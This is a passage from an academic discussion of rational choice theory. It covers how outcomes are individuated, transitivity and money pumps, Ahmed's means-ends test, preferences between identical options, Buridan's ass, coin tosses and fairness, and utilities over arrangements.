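The second principle, which Buchak draws from James Dreier, is that two outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. The woman prefers the left cup, so for her there are two outcomes, while for someone who doesn't care which cup he gets there is only one. This principle can never count against any single preference, because having the preference is enough to make the outcomes different.

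Taken literally, however, the rule that two outcomes are the same if the agent has no preference between them fails when preferences have gaps. Jane, the electrician, has no preference between being an astronaut and being a singer, with or without a $100 bonus for singing. Both singing options would then be the same outcome as being an astronaut, and therefore the same as each other, although she prefers the one with the bonus.

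The third principle, drawn from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is that two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in some property the agent desires or wants to avoid. If the woman wants a cup that stands on the left, position is such a property and there are two outcomes. If she says she has no such desire and just prefers this cup to that one, the principle's implication is less clear, because we would have to decide whether being a particular cup is a property.

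Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's principle is separate from Dreier's. The properties a person desires are her reasons for her preferences, so a theorist who looks for either should arrive at the same description. Jane seems to be an exception, because singing and space travel differ in many properties she cares about. Pettit's principle therefore counts them as two outcomes, as it should, even though she has no preference between them.

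### Preferences that no choice could show

In his fourth step, Broome argues that transitivity would still apply to the finer outcomes but would exclude no pattern of *choices*. Maurice prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. But nobody can offer him that choice, because staying at home is cowardly once mountaineering is on offer.

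Broome's case depends heavily on this. If transitivity restricted only preferences that a person could never act on, it would not help her decide what to do or help anyone else criticise what she did. Such a preference is even hard to define. Broome's working definition in *Ethics out of Economics* is that a person prefers A to B if she would choose A given a choice between them, but there is no such choice to imagine for Maurice.

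Dreier calls these *non-practical* preferences and thinks that people do have them. Maurice can imagine that staying at home would not be cowardly and ask whether he would then prefer it to climbing. His preferences are transitive if he would, but if he would still rather climb, they are intransitive even after "home" is split into two options. Transitivity therefore rules out some preferences even when a person draws her own distinctions. Non-practical preferences are less eccentric than they may sound, because Savage's theory already requires people to rank acts that nobody could perform, as Filipović acknowledges.

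### What a Humean can say

Dreier's account lets a moderate Humean deny that preferences are consistent whenever we could describe them as consistent. Suppose Maurice has a neighbour who makes the same three choices but has never thought about cowardice, and who doesn't mind which alternative he turns down to stay at home. We could describe him as having Maurice's preferences, but the description would be false. In a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote, Dreier writes that where the agent lacks the unusual preference, the apparent breach of the axiom "might be a real violation". The neighbour's own preferences make him irrational, so we can criticise him without forbidding anyone from caring about cowardice or anything else.

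The drawback is that an observer can't tell the two men apart by watching them. Dreier suggests asking them. Baccelli and Mongin reply that the observer must find out both whether a person can draw the distinction and whether she ranks the outcomes as the theorist supposes. Someone choosing a piece of cake may know which piece it would be polite to take and not care. Baccelli and Mongin think questions can settle simple cases, such as why a woman declined an invitation to tea once her host had offered cocaine as well, but they expect the answer in Allais's case to be too vague. A person may say that she would have regretted gambling, which fits several descriptions of the outcomes, including some that don't mention regret.

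Even so, they prefer Dreier's principle to the other two. They would keep Broome's as a stopgap for cases where asking the person is impractical and the reason is obvious enough that the theorist can charitably assume the person has it.

Filipović objects that Herb also passes Dreier's test. Herb likes having a Fiat when the alternative is a Renault better than having a Volkswagen, and better than having a Fiat when the alternative is a Volkswagen, so his non-practical preferences are consistent. Filipović argues that if Herb counts as rational, the test can't explain what was wrong with cyclic preferences, and any other cycle could pass in the same way.

 

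A Humean can answer that Herb breaks Hume's own rule about fitting means to ends. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, the rule is that if you prefer the result of one action to that of another, and have no preference between the actions themselves, it is irrational to prefer the second action. Herb's only aim is a high return. Fiat shares pay the same whether he turned down Renault or Volkswagen to get them, so at least one of his choices must work against his aim, unless he has a false belief about the returns. If he says he also cares, for its own sake, which share he turned down, then a high return isn't his only aim, and it is no longer obvious that he has made a mistake.

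This doesn't answer the general worry. Filipović himself says the main problem is that a person with the right attitudes could make any pattern of choices, not Herb. A moderate Humean has to accept that, but she can still deny that everyone who makes those choices has the right attitudes.

Another reply is that Broome expects decision theory to judge how a problem is described, which was never its job. On this view, which Filipović also discusses, the theory takes a description as given and assumes that it includes everything relevant to the agent. Maurice is irrational if only the three destinations matter to him, but not if cowardice matters too. He can't escape criticism by switching between these descriptions, because they can't both be complete. Judging whether a description is a good one is left to some other theory. One reason to separate the two tasks is that if a single theory judged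 both the description and the preferences, we couldn't say which was at fault when they conflicted.

This reply shows that the axioms have content once we have a description. It doesn't help much with Broome's question, since Herb would say that the rejected share is relevant to him and ought to be in the description. If the other theory excludes it anyway, then Filipović is right that this theory, and not the assumption of completeness, constrains Herb's preferences. A Humean will then want to know what justifies excluding something that a person considers relevant.

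### Filipović's dilemma

Filipović thinks that every attempt to limit the splitting of outcomes runs into one of two problems. If the agent's own interests decide which differences count, the limit is too permissive. The agent uses the same interests to divide up the outcomes and to rank them, so the division will nearly always suit the ranking. Banning differences that consist only in what else was on offer doesn't help. Herb could still say that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War, and bring this up only when he compares Fiat with Volkswagen.

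If something other than the agent's interests decides which differences the agent may care about, we need a theory of which interests are good enough, and Broome's justifiers show how hard it is to supply one. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that cowardice plays no part. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly because he had turned down a chance to climb one. If feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we need to explain why Herb's hatred of Fiat against Volkswagen doesn't. Otherwise, we need to explain to Maurice why he should ignore a feeling that matters to him. It seems we can't settle whether the feeling makes the outcome worse without already knowing whether he may rationally treat the outcomes as different.

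The further theory would also have to account for circumstances, because whether it is cowardly to refuse a climb depends partly on what people around Maurice regard as cowardly. Two people could then have the same preferences for the same reasons, yet only one of them be rational. The transitivity axiom would also lose some of its appeal, since "preferences should be transitive under the correct description" is much less obvious than "preferences should be transitive".

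The finer description also does not protect Maurice from losing money. Suppose he has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to stay at home. Someone then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays to go and ends up where he started, with less money. His preferences among the four outcomes were transitive throughout. Broome considers this unfair to Maurice because the last offer made what he had worse, as if someone had stolen his shirt and then sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader used no trick and no information that Maurice lacked, so if a money pump is supposed to show why transitivity matters in practice, having transitive preferences should have protected him.

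Broome's shirt example shows why being exploited in this way isn't evidence that Maurice is irrational. Filipović shows that we can't then use money pumps to argue for transitivity among finely described outcomes, because the pump works whether or not the victim's preferences are transitive.

Filipović's own remedy is to describe outcomes only by what a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 still count as different outcomes, since the difference remains whatever else was on offer. The left cup and the right cup also count as different, so the woman may prefer one of them. Maurice's two ways of staying at home count as the same outcome, so his preferences are circular, and Filipović would let him keep them. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he can take the first one available and stop, and nobody will take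 his money through a series of trades. This works only because his preferences among the three no longer influence what he does. Filipović presents the proposal as a draft and leaves open which rule of choice is best in which situations.

### Ahmed's test of means against ends

Arif Ahmed, in *Rational choice*, starts from the idea that if someone is irrational, we should be able to show her something wrong with her choices that she herself would recognise. He proposes that choices are irrational when the means a person takes would, in some possible sequence of decisions, frustrate her own ends.

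To state this exactly, let T be a sequence of decisions in which everything depends on what she chooses, and let T* be the set of all the outcomes she could reach in it. C(T*) is the set of outcomes she would be prepared to take if she could choose directly from T*. C*(T) is the set of outcomes she might actually reach by going through the sequence, choosing at each point as she is disposed to. She is rational if and only if, for every possible T,

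C*(T) ⊆ C(T*).

In words, she never ends up with something that she wouldn't have accepted at the start.

Ahmed gives the example of a guest at a party. Whenever she has to choose between two amounts of wine, she takes the larger, but if she could choose from all the amounts available, she would have exactly one glass. Her host offers her a glass and, if she accepts, will offer her a second. If she declines the first, she gets none, but if she accepts it, she will accept the second too. She can't get the one glass she wants, and the only obstacle is her own disposition to choose. If she foresaw this, she would gladly let the host limit her to one.

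This test doesn't forbid circular preferences. Take Maurice's three choices, with the destinations as outcomes, and add what he would do if all three were available:

| Available | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Home, Rome | home | home |
| Rome, mountaineering | Rome | Rome |
| Home, mountaineering | mountaineering | mountaineering |
| All three | home or Rome | home only |
| Rational on Ahmed's test? | can be | no |

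In the second version, suppose he must first pick one of two brochures. One offers home or mountaineering, and the other offers Rome or mountaineering. He would choose mountaineering from the first and Rome from the second, so he can't end up at home, the one outcome he wanted. In the first version, he can pick the second brochure and go to Rome, which he was happy with. Ahmed shows that someone with the first version's preferences over outcomes can always make his intermediate choices so that he ends up with an acceptable outcome.

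The same reasoning applies whichever single destination he insists on. Maurice would probably choose Rome if all three were available, since staying at home would be cowardly and mountains frighten him. If he is given one brochure with home and Rome and another with home and mountaineering, he will end up at home or on a mountain, so he fails the test on these descriptions. He fails because he has both circular preferences and a unique favourite. He passes if he would settle for any two of the three.

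Although the test is about means, it also limits ends. For example, if a woman would take the left cup when the only alternative is the middle one, and also when the only alternative is the right one, she must be willing to take it from all three. Otherwise, we could put the left and middle cups on one tray and the left and right cups on another, and let her pick a tray. Whichever she picked, she might end up with a cup she wouldn't have accepted from all three. The limit still allows her to want any of the cups.

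Ahmed's test allows circular preferences, but it is stricter about risk. An appendix to *Rational choice* extends it to uncertainty and derives a principle close to Savage's sure-thing principle. To see how the argument works, suppose again that both of Allais's choices run in stages, but that the agent chooses only once she learns that the ball is among the first eleven. She then faces the same decision in both versions, between 100 million for certain and the gamble on 500 million. If she takes the certain money, she follows the safer plan in the version where she wanted the riskier one, and if she gambles, she follows the riskier plan in the version where she wanted the safer one. Either way, her choices frustrate her ends in one of the versions.

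The argument assumes that the agent will treat the two decisions alike. Someone who would feel regret in only one of them will say that they are different, so we must again ask which differences count. Ahmed begins from a fixed set of outcomes and so doesn't settle that question by definition. But since the aim is to find criticisms that would move the agent herself, it seems natural to let her say which outcomes she regards as different, provided she is honest.

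Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, is more permissive about risk. She agrees that being drained by a money pump is often a failure to take good means to one's ends, but she points out that a person can avoid this without giving up circular preferences, by acting against them at the crucial moment or changing them temporarily. Only someone who also wants her dispositions to choose to stay the same over time and across situations has a reason to give up the circle permanently. Thoma reaches the same conclusion about the sure-thing principle.

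A woman who prefers the left cup for no reason passes Ahmed's test, as long as the preference doesn't interfere with her other ends. Ahmed defends such preferences with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays, but cares equally about pain on every other future day. Parfit thought it irrational of him to prefer agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on a Wednesday, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain. Ahmed replies that we couldn't change the man's preference by telling him this. Having no reason to keep the preference doesn't give him a reason to change it.

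## Preferring one of two identical options

By Ahmed's test, a woman can prefer the left of two identical cups for no reason and still be rational. But people call options identical in several different situations, and in some of them both options are the same outcome, so she can't rank one above the other.

### One outcome under two descriptions

A café might list a house blend and a Colombian coffee at the same price and fill both orders from the same pot. A customer might still strictly prefer to order the Colombian. If the outcome is just what she drinks, both orders have the same outcome and therefore the same utility, so no utility function can represent her preference.

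If she doesn't know about the pot, she isn't ranking a drink above itself, because as far as she knows the two orders could bring different drinks. Suppose she would pay 50 cents extra for real Colombian coffee and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that both orders come from the same pot. If she values small sums in proportion to their size, ordering the Colombian is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 cents extra to her. Once she learns about the pot, ordering the Colombian should be worth nothing extra.

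If she keeps paying more after that, she may enjoy ordering Colombian coffee by name. Ordering it by name is then part of what she gets, so the outcomes differ. But if she insists that she cares only about what is in the cup, she prefers a thing to itself. The people who ranked one listing of a Paris weekend above another holiday, and a second listing of the same weekend below it, were in a similar position. If we count the two listings as one outcome, its utility would have to be both higher and lower than the other holiday's.

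### Matching objects in different places

The cups on the table are a different case because, even if they match down to the last atom, each choice leaves a different cup on the table. Once the two outcomes are listed separately, a utility function can represent a preference for either cup or indifference between them. A theorist who thinks position is too trivial to care about can demand indifference, but she needs a further principle, such as Broome's.

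Most everyday examples of identical options are like this, such as cans on a shelf and new banknotes in a drawer. Philosophers have long disputed whether any two objects match exactly, and what it would mean if they did.

Gottfried Leibniz thought that things with all the same properties are one and the same thing, a principle called the *identity of indiscernibles*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* explains that the principle becomes trivial if anything can count as a property. Of two cups, only the left one has the property of being identical with the left cup, and the same reasoning shows that any two objects differ in at least one property. In Max Black's (1952) dialogue, *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, one speaker offers this argument as a proof of the principle, and the other replies that it shows only that different things are different.

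A more interesting principle has to exclude such properties. On a strong version, close to Leibniz's own, two things always differ in some intrinsic quality, roughly one that doesn't depend on their surroundings. Leibniz answered the apparent counterexamples of leaves and drops of water by saying that they may differ in ways we can't see. Two cans of Pepsi fresh from the factory may also differ, since one might have an extra atom. Elementary particles are a harder case, because physicists don't need to posit intrinsic differences between one electron and another.

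A weaker version also counts relations to other things if we can describe them without naming a particular object, so being next to a tower counts but being next to the Eiffel Tower doesn't. Two cups that match internally are not a counterexample to this version if one of them is nearer to a window.

One of Leibniz's arguments for the strong version concerns a choice between identical options. Suppose God had made two objects that were exactly alike. He would have had to put one here and the other there, although the world would have been just as good if he had swapped them. He would therefore have had no reason to place them as he did. Since God never acts without a reason, Leibniz concludes, he made no such objects.

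The argument assumes that God's only reason for creating one world rather than another would be that it is better. It also assumes that exchanging the objects would have produced a different world, since otherwise God would have had no decision to make.

### Black's two spheres

Black's dialogue contains the most influential counterexample to the principle, and it applies to the weaker version too. It describes a universe that contains only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same colour and temperature. Each is two miles from a sphere exactly like itself. The spheres share every quality and every relation that we can describe without naming one of them, yet there are two.

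Some philosophers reply that the description fits a single sphere just as well, if space allows a sphere to be two miles from itself. Others point out that each sphere is two miles from the other but not from itself. That is a good reason to say there are two spheres, but it is equally true of both, so it doesn't tell us which is which.

Robert Adams argued in Black's favour in 1979. A universe in which one sphere is a degree hotter than the other seems possible, and if it is, it is hard to see why the two couldn't have had the same temperature. Critics answer that someone who doubts Black's universe has no more reason to accept this step than the original example.

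The dialogue also bears on what it takes to prefer one of two such things. When the first speaker calls one of the spheres *a*, the second asks which one he means. The first compares this to someone who is told to take any book off the shelf and asks "Which?" The second rejects the comparison because nobody can single out a sphere in that universe the way you can take a book off a shelf. He compares naming a sphere to naming a spider in his garden, which you can do only if you first catch one or find a description that fits only that spider.

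A traveller who entered the universe could call the sphere on her left Castor and prefer it to the other sphere, Pollux. But her arrival gives the spheres different relations to her, so her situation is like that of the woman with two cups. Anyone who can take one of two objects can already tell it from the other, even if only because it is within reach of her left hand.

Black's second speaker then describes a universe that is symmetrical about a central point, so that everything in it has an exact counterpart on the opposite side. A woman at a table there would have a double at a matching table. Because she can point to the left cup on her own table, she could prefer it to the one on her double's, although no general description distinguishes the two. So her preference doesn't depend on even the weaker version of Leibniz's principle.

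### When only the identities differ

Now suppose two situations differ only in which cup stands where. In one, cup A is on the left and cup B is on the right. In the other, they are swapped. Are these two outcomes or one?

If someone swaps the cups in front of her, the situations with and without the swap are clearly distinct, since only one history contains it. They are also distinct if A was a present from her mother and B came from a shop. To remove such differences, we have to imagine that the cups had each other's histories from the beginning, so that B was the present and A came from the shop. Every fact we can state without naming a cup would then be the same in both situations.

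Leibniz's principle concerns two objects within one situation, but here we are comparing two complete situations, so the principle doesn't settle this case directly. *Haecceitism*, from a Latin word for "thisness", is the view that two complete situations can be distinct even when they differ only in which individual is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz's principle excludes haecceitism if we apply it to possible worlds as well as to the objects in them. Two worlds with no general difference between them would then be the same world.

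This seems to matter little when the objects are cups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) begins with a more personal example, a history in which you never exist and someone else, called Double, lives a life exactly like yours, with the same body and thoughts. You might well prefer the actual history. If haecceitism is true, this is an ordinary preference between outcomes, but if it is false, you are like the café customer who prefers one name for her coffee to another.

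David Lewis proposed a compromise for cases like a pair of twins who exchange lives. He thought the life the second-born twin leads in this world can also represent a way the firstborn's life could have gone. The firstborn therefore has two possibilities and can prefer one of them, without our needing a second world exactly like ours except that she was born second.

Expected utility theory is compatible with either side of this dispute. If the list of outcomes includes both "A left, B right" and "B left, A right", a utility function can assign them 1 and 0. If it includes only "a cup of this kind on each side", both arrangements get the same number. Someone who is wrong about haecceitism can still have consistent preferences over what she believes to be possible, as the café customer did before she learned about the pot.

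### Buridan's ass

Someone who is indifferent between two cups still has to take one of them if she wants a drink. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle mentions a man who is as hungry as he is thirsty, stands equally far from food and drink, and so cannot move. Aristotle was ridiculing the idea that the Earth stays where it is because it has no more reason to move one way than another.

Around the end of the eleventh century, the theologian al-Ghazali replaced the food and drink with two equally tempting dates. He was defending the belief that God created the world at a particular moment, although no moment was better than any other. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, quotes his conclusion that anyone who studies how choice works must admit a quality whose nature is "to differentiate between two similar things". Al-Ghazali accepted that a person can face two exactly equal options and inferred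 that she can choose between them without a reason. Leibniz instead concluded that exactly equal options don't exist, because he denied that anyone chooses without a reason.

In the best-known version, a hungry ass stands between two identical bales of hay and starves because nothing inclines it towards either. The ass is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, although it doesn't appear in his surviving works. His critics probably invented it to mock his view that the will follows the judgement of reason.

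Later rationalists mostly treated the tie as a defect in the chooser. Descartes called indifference the lowest grade of freedom and thought it showed a lack of knowledge. Leibniz held that small perceptions we don't notice always incline us toward one option. The twentieth-century statistician Bruno de Finetti likewise thought apparently equal cases differ in ways that are unknown or irrelevant.

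Champagne answers that a person can be indifferent between two objects that aren't identical. We could tell a shopper the weight of two soup cans to as many decimal places as she likes. Eventually either the weights match or she stops caring about the difference, and in both cases she is indifferent. So shoppers could still be indifferent between cans every day, even if Leibniz is right that no two are exactly alike.

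In *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?*, Weintraub (2012) distinguishes whether the ass can choose a bale when nothing inclines it either way from whether it can do so rationally. She answers yes to both questions. On her view, choice is possible when no option is better than the others, and it is perfectly reasonable to choose an option without a sufficient reason for it.

Whether the ass can move is a question about causes, and the computer scientist Leslie Lamport has shown that it is a serious one. Suppose we move straw from the left bale to the right one, a little at a time, and repeat the experiment after each change. At first the ass is at the left bale after a minute, and by the end it is at the right one. If its position after a minute varies continuously with how the straw is divided, some division must leave it between the bales. A rule such as "if the bales are equal, go left"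 doesn't help, because the ass then has to decide whether they are equal, and that decision has borderline cases too.

This shows only that, for any time limit, some arrangement of the straw would leave the ass undecided when the time is up, not that the ass will starve. The arrangement would have to be extraordinarily precise, and in practice a breath of wind or a twitch of a muscle would upset it.

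Expected utility theory easily answers the question about rationality. If each bale has a utility of 10 and starving has a utility of 0, going left and going right both have the highest expected utility, so either is permissible and standing still is not. The ass has no reason to go left rather than right, but it has an excellent reason to go either way rather than stay where it is. It would be equally rational for the ass to go left every time, to alternate, or to go whichever way its head happened to be turned.

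### Picking and choosing

Edna Ullmann‐Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser named this kind of decision in their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*. By their definition, a person *chooses* when what she takes "is determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives (quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*), and *picks* when she is indifferent between them and takes one anyway.

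The standard example is a row of Campbell's soup cans in a supermarket. A shopper may choose tomato soup over mushroom, and may choose to buy one can instead of two, but she picks the particular can. Ullmann-Margalit thought picking was very common, especially in commercial societies, where life would be much harder if people tried to choose every time. Sunstein adds that picking is easier than choosing, and that it sometimes makes sense for government officials to pick.

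Champagne thinks that calling the shopper indifferent describes her state before she acted but doesn't explain why she took this can. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that one option might have been more noticeable. Champagne objects that any such cause would turn picking into choosing, and he prefers to credit people with a separate power to pick.

The objection doesn't fit the definition, which says that a shopper chooses only if her preferences determine which can she takes. If one can catches her eye because the light falls on it, the light explains why she took it, but she may have no preference for well-lit cans, and she wouldn't have paid a penny more for this one. Champagne is right that her utilities can't explain which can she took. This limits expected utility theory as a way of predicting behaviour, but not as an account of what she may rationally do.

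Champagne also sees no important difference between being stuck between two identical cans and being stuck between a can of soup and a banana. If the utilities are equal, both cases are ties. But many people who can't decide between soup and a banana have no settled ranking of the two, like Jane with her careers. Identical objects make better examples of ties because we can be surer that the person is indifferent.

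### Tossing a coin

Under expected utility theory, a person who is indifferent between two options may break the tie however she likes, but she must also be indifferent between either option and a coin toss to decide between them.

This follows because the average of two equal utilities is that same utility. For a fair coin, we can also derive the restriction without mentioning utilities. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2010) use a weak form of the independence axiom that applies only to fair coins. A toss that gives option A on either heads or tails amounts to A for certain. If we replace the A on tails with option B, which she likes equally, independence requires her to like the new toss as much as the old one. She should therefore refuse to pay even a penny either to toss the coin or to avoid tossing it.

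Not every theory of rational choice has this consequence. Doody points out in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* that Lara Buchak's theory of risk often forbids risk-averse people to settle a tie with a coin. For example, the value of a gamble to a cautious person might depend on the squares of its probabilities. If she can have either 25 units of utility for certain or an even chance of 100 units or nothing, the gamble is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her, so she is indifferent.

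If she tosses a coin to decide between them, she has a 75 per cent chance of at least 25 units and a 25 per cent chance of the full 100. On Buchak's theory, she squares the first chance and applies it to the first 25 units, then squares the second and applies it to the remaining 75:

0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75.

She would rather have either option outright than toss a coin to choose between them. This preference disappears if both options are certain, as with two identical cups, because she then gets the same utility whichever side comes up.

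Other people like settling ties with a coin. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, defends this with the case of someone who visited two restaurants years ago and liked only one, but can't remember which. If the better restaurant has a utility of 10 and the worse one 5, each has an expected utility of 7.5, and so does a coin toss between them. But people tend to regret a bad result less when they attribute it to luck. Suppose regret lowers her utility by 2 if she picks the worse restaurant herself, but only by 1 if the coin picks it. She has a 50% chance of getting the worse restaurant either way, so the expected utility is 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 if she picks for herself and 7.5 − 0.5 = 7 if she tosses the coin.

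This doesn't violate the restriction, because the toss leads to different outcomes from the ones she could have picked herself. It also gives her no reason to toss a coin for identical cups, since neither cup could turn out to be the worse one. Shao discusses an objection from the philosopher Eugene Chislenko, who points out that the person tossing the coin first has to decide which coin to use and which side stands for which restaurant. She can't make all these decisions by tossing more coins, so at some point she simply has to pick.

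### The mother who tosses a coin

The coin toss is a bigger problem for the theory when the tie is between people. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother with one treat that she can't divide between her daughter and son. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either. Like the parent with one old car, she violates independence if the only outcomes are "the daughter gets it" and "the son gets it".

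Machina was developing an example from Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a response to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 argument for a form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi assumed that society's preferences, like each person's, should obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that society should be indifferent between two policies whenever every individual is. It follows that society should rank policies by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Diamond was willing to accept the sure-thing principle for individuals but not for society, because he thought society could also care about how it reaches its decisions.

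Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, present Diamond's case as a decision about who should receive a single good, Robbie or Bobbie:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Robbie | Robbie has it | Robbie has it |
| Give it to Bobbie | Bobbie has it | Bobbie has it |
| Toss for it | Bobbie has it | Robbie has it |

If the person deciding doesn't mind who has the good, she is indifferent between the outcomes of all three options, whether the coin lands heads or tails. By a principle called *state dominance*, options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however things turn out. She should therefore be indifferent between the three options. But the table doesn't show that only tossing the coin gives both people a chance.

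The usual reply is that the description of an outcome should include whether it was reached fairly. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "the daughter gets the treat because her mother decided so". Suppose the mother assigns a utility of 11 to either child getting the treat after a fair toss, and 10 to either child getting it by her decision. The toss then has an expected utility of 11, so she is right to prefer it. She also obeys the restriction on ties, because she is indifferent between the two possible results of the toss and the toss is exactly as good as either.

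This reply also helps with a problem that Machina raised. After losing the toss, the son reminds his mother that she preferred tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and demands another toss. She answers that he has had his chance. If she cares only about who gets the treat and with what chance, and considers only what can still happen, the son has a good argument, and whichever child loses next can repeat it. If fairness is part of the outcome, she can explain why one toss is enough. Giving her daughter the treat now has a utility of 11, because the fair toss has already happened, and another toss would also have an expected utility of 11.

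The redescription is easier to defend than the one that added regret to Allais's choices, because anyone can check whether the mother tossed a coin without guessing how she feels. But it too creates an outcome that nobody can guarantee, because a toss that the daughter is sure to win isn't fair.

Fairness also comes in degrees. A draw that gives one child a 90 per cent chance is less fair than a coin toss but fairer than no draw. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances have diminishing value, so that a 50 per cent chance of the treat is worth more than half as much to a child as the treat itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a chance of p is worth the square root of p. The total value for both children is then 1 if the mother gives the treat to one of them outright, about 1.26 for a draw with chances of 90 and 10 per cent, and about 1.41 for a fair toss. Bradley and Stefánsson don't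 decide whether to include these chances in the outcomes, which would preserve state dominance, or to leave them out and abandon it.

The conflict can arise without an exact tie. In an example from Fudenberg and Levine, someone would rather have $8 for himself and $5 for you than $7 each. Now suppose a coin toss will give him $1,000 and you nothing on heads, and he can choose what happens on tails. He may then prefer $7 each on tails, because heads would already favour him heavily. This change of preference violates independence if the outcomes are only sums of money. Fudenberg and Levine show that five leading economic models of fairness can't account for it when extended to lotteries by taking expected utilities. Those models describe a person who cares how unequal the final amounts are, but not how unequal the chances were.

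We could also keep the simple outcomes and deny that the mother has to obey independence. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends a view of this kind. Its argument depends on whether a person's attitudes to gambles are among her ends or only reflect the value of the gambles' possible outcomes. If the mother values an even chance for its own sake, she cares about more than who ends up with the treat, so doing badly in that respect doesn't show that she is irrational.

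A woman is indifferent between two identical cups but would pay a penny to choose between them by tossing a coin. She can't appeal to fairness, because neither cup has a claim to be taken. She may enjoy tossing coins, in which case the toss is part of what she pays for. If she gets nothing from the toss except a cup, no utility function over cups and pennies has expected values that match her preferences.

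## Preferences about position and arrangement

People also care about how things are arranged, whether or not they take any of them. Suppose a café owner puts three red cups and two blue ones in a row on a shelf, and she wants the colours to alternate. Her outcomes are the possible arrangements, and a utility function assigns a number to each.

### Arrangements as outcomes

If she keeps track of every cup, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 arrangements. If only the colours matter to her, there are 10. She can rearrange the red cups among themselves in 6 ways and the blue cups in 2 without changing the pattern of colours, so each pattern covers 12 of the 120 arrangements. One utility function that suits her counts the neighbouring pairs that differ in colour:

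| Utility | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 4 | RBRBR |
| 3 | BRBRR, BRRBR, RBRRB, RRBRB |
| 2 | BRRRB, RBBRR, RRBBR |
| 1 | BBRRR, RRRBB |

We can extend this function to all 120 arrangements by giving each one the utility of its pattern. Swapping two cups of the same colour then never changes the utility. This condition describes this owner's preferences and isn't an axiom that everyone has to obey. If one of the red cups were a present from her mother and she wanted it at the front, her preferences would break the condition, and we would represent them with a different function over the 120 arrangements. The theory doesn't require a preference for tidy patterns either. Each of the 3,628,800 strict rankings of the ten patterns has a utility function, including those that put BRRBR first for no reason.

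The practical difficulty is the number of outcomes. To represent her attitudes to gambles, we need the right utility for every pattern. We can set two of the ten utilities freely, to fix the zero and the unit, but we have to measure the other eight. With ten cups of each colour there would be 184,756 patterns, and nobody could answer questions about them all.

### Why we can't value each place separately

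We can't always work out how much the owner values an arrangement by asking her what a red or a blue cup is worth to her in each place and adding up the values. This shortcut does work for someone who just wants the red cups as far to the left as possible.

Take a table with two places, each of which can hold a red or a blue cup, and a woman who wants the cups to match. She ranks red-red and blue-blue above both mixed pairs. Suppose her utility were the sum of a value f for the cup on the left and a value g for the cup on the right. She prefers red-red to blue-red, so

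f(red) + g(red) > f(blue) + g(red), and therefore f(red) > f(blue).

She also prefers blue-blue to red-blue, so

f(blue) + g(blue) > f(red) + g(blue), and therefore f(blue) > f(red).

These can't both be true, so no such sum exists. But a utility function over whole pairs can represent her preferences by assigning 1 to matching pairs and 0 to mixed ones.

The café owner's preferences fail in the same way, although the number of cups of each colour never changes. She prefers RBRBR to RBBRR, so a blue cup would have to add more utility in fourth place than in third. But she is indifferent between BRBRR and BRRBR, which also differ only in whether a blue cup is third or fourth.

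Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz (2008) give a more familiar example in *Preference Aggregation with Graphical Utility Models*. A diner wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish. He prefers meat to fish if both come with the matching wine, or if both come with the wrong one, and he always prefers cake to sorbet. With red wine he would rather have meat than fish, and with white wine he would rather have fish than meat, so meat can't have a fixed value of its own. Dessert can, so we can give meat with red wine 6, fish with white wine 4, meat with white wine 2 and fish with red wine 0, and then add 1 for cake.

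If he wanted cake after fish but sorbet after meat, we could add a value for the main course and wine to a value for the main course and dessert. The owner's utility function also has this form, since it adds up values for four overlapping neighbouring pairs. In *GAI-Networks*, Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz point out that sums of values for overlapping groups can describe every complete and transitive ranking of such combinations. For a finite menu, this follows because one group can contain everything. The method saves work only when the groups are small. With ten main courses, ten wines and ten desserts, two tables of 100 numbers would replace one of 1,000.

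Adding separate values for each feature can also rank certain outcomes correctly but fail to rank gambles correctly. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) describes someone whose utility is 5 if she is healthy and wealthy, 2 if she is only healthy, 1 if she is only wealthy and 0 if she is neither. Two points for health and one for wealth would put these outcomes in the right order. Suppose one lottery makes all four outcomes equally likely, and another gives her an equal chance of being both or neither. Health has a probability of one half in each lottery, and so does wealth, so a sum of separate values would make the lotteries equally good. But their expected utilities are 2 and 2.5, respectively. Utility is a sum of separate values exactly when a person cares only about the probability of each feature, not about whether the features occur together.

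The woman who wants matching cups cares whether one coin toss settles both colours or each cup gets its own toss. With separate tosses, the cups match half the time and her expected utility is 0.5. With a single toss, they always match and her expected utility is 1.

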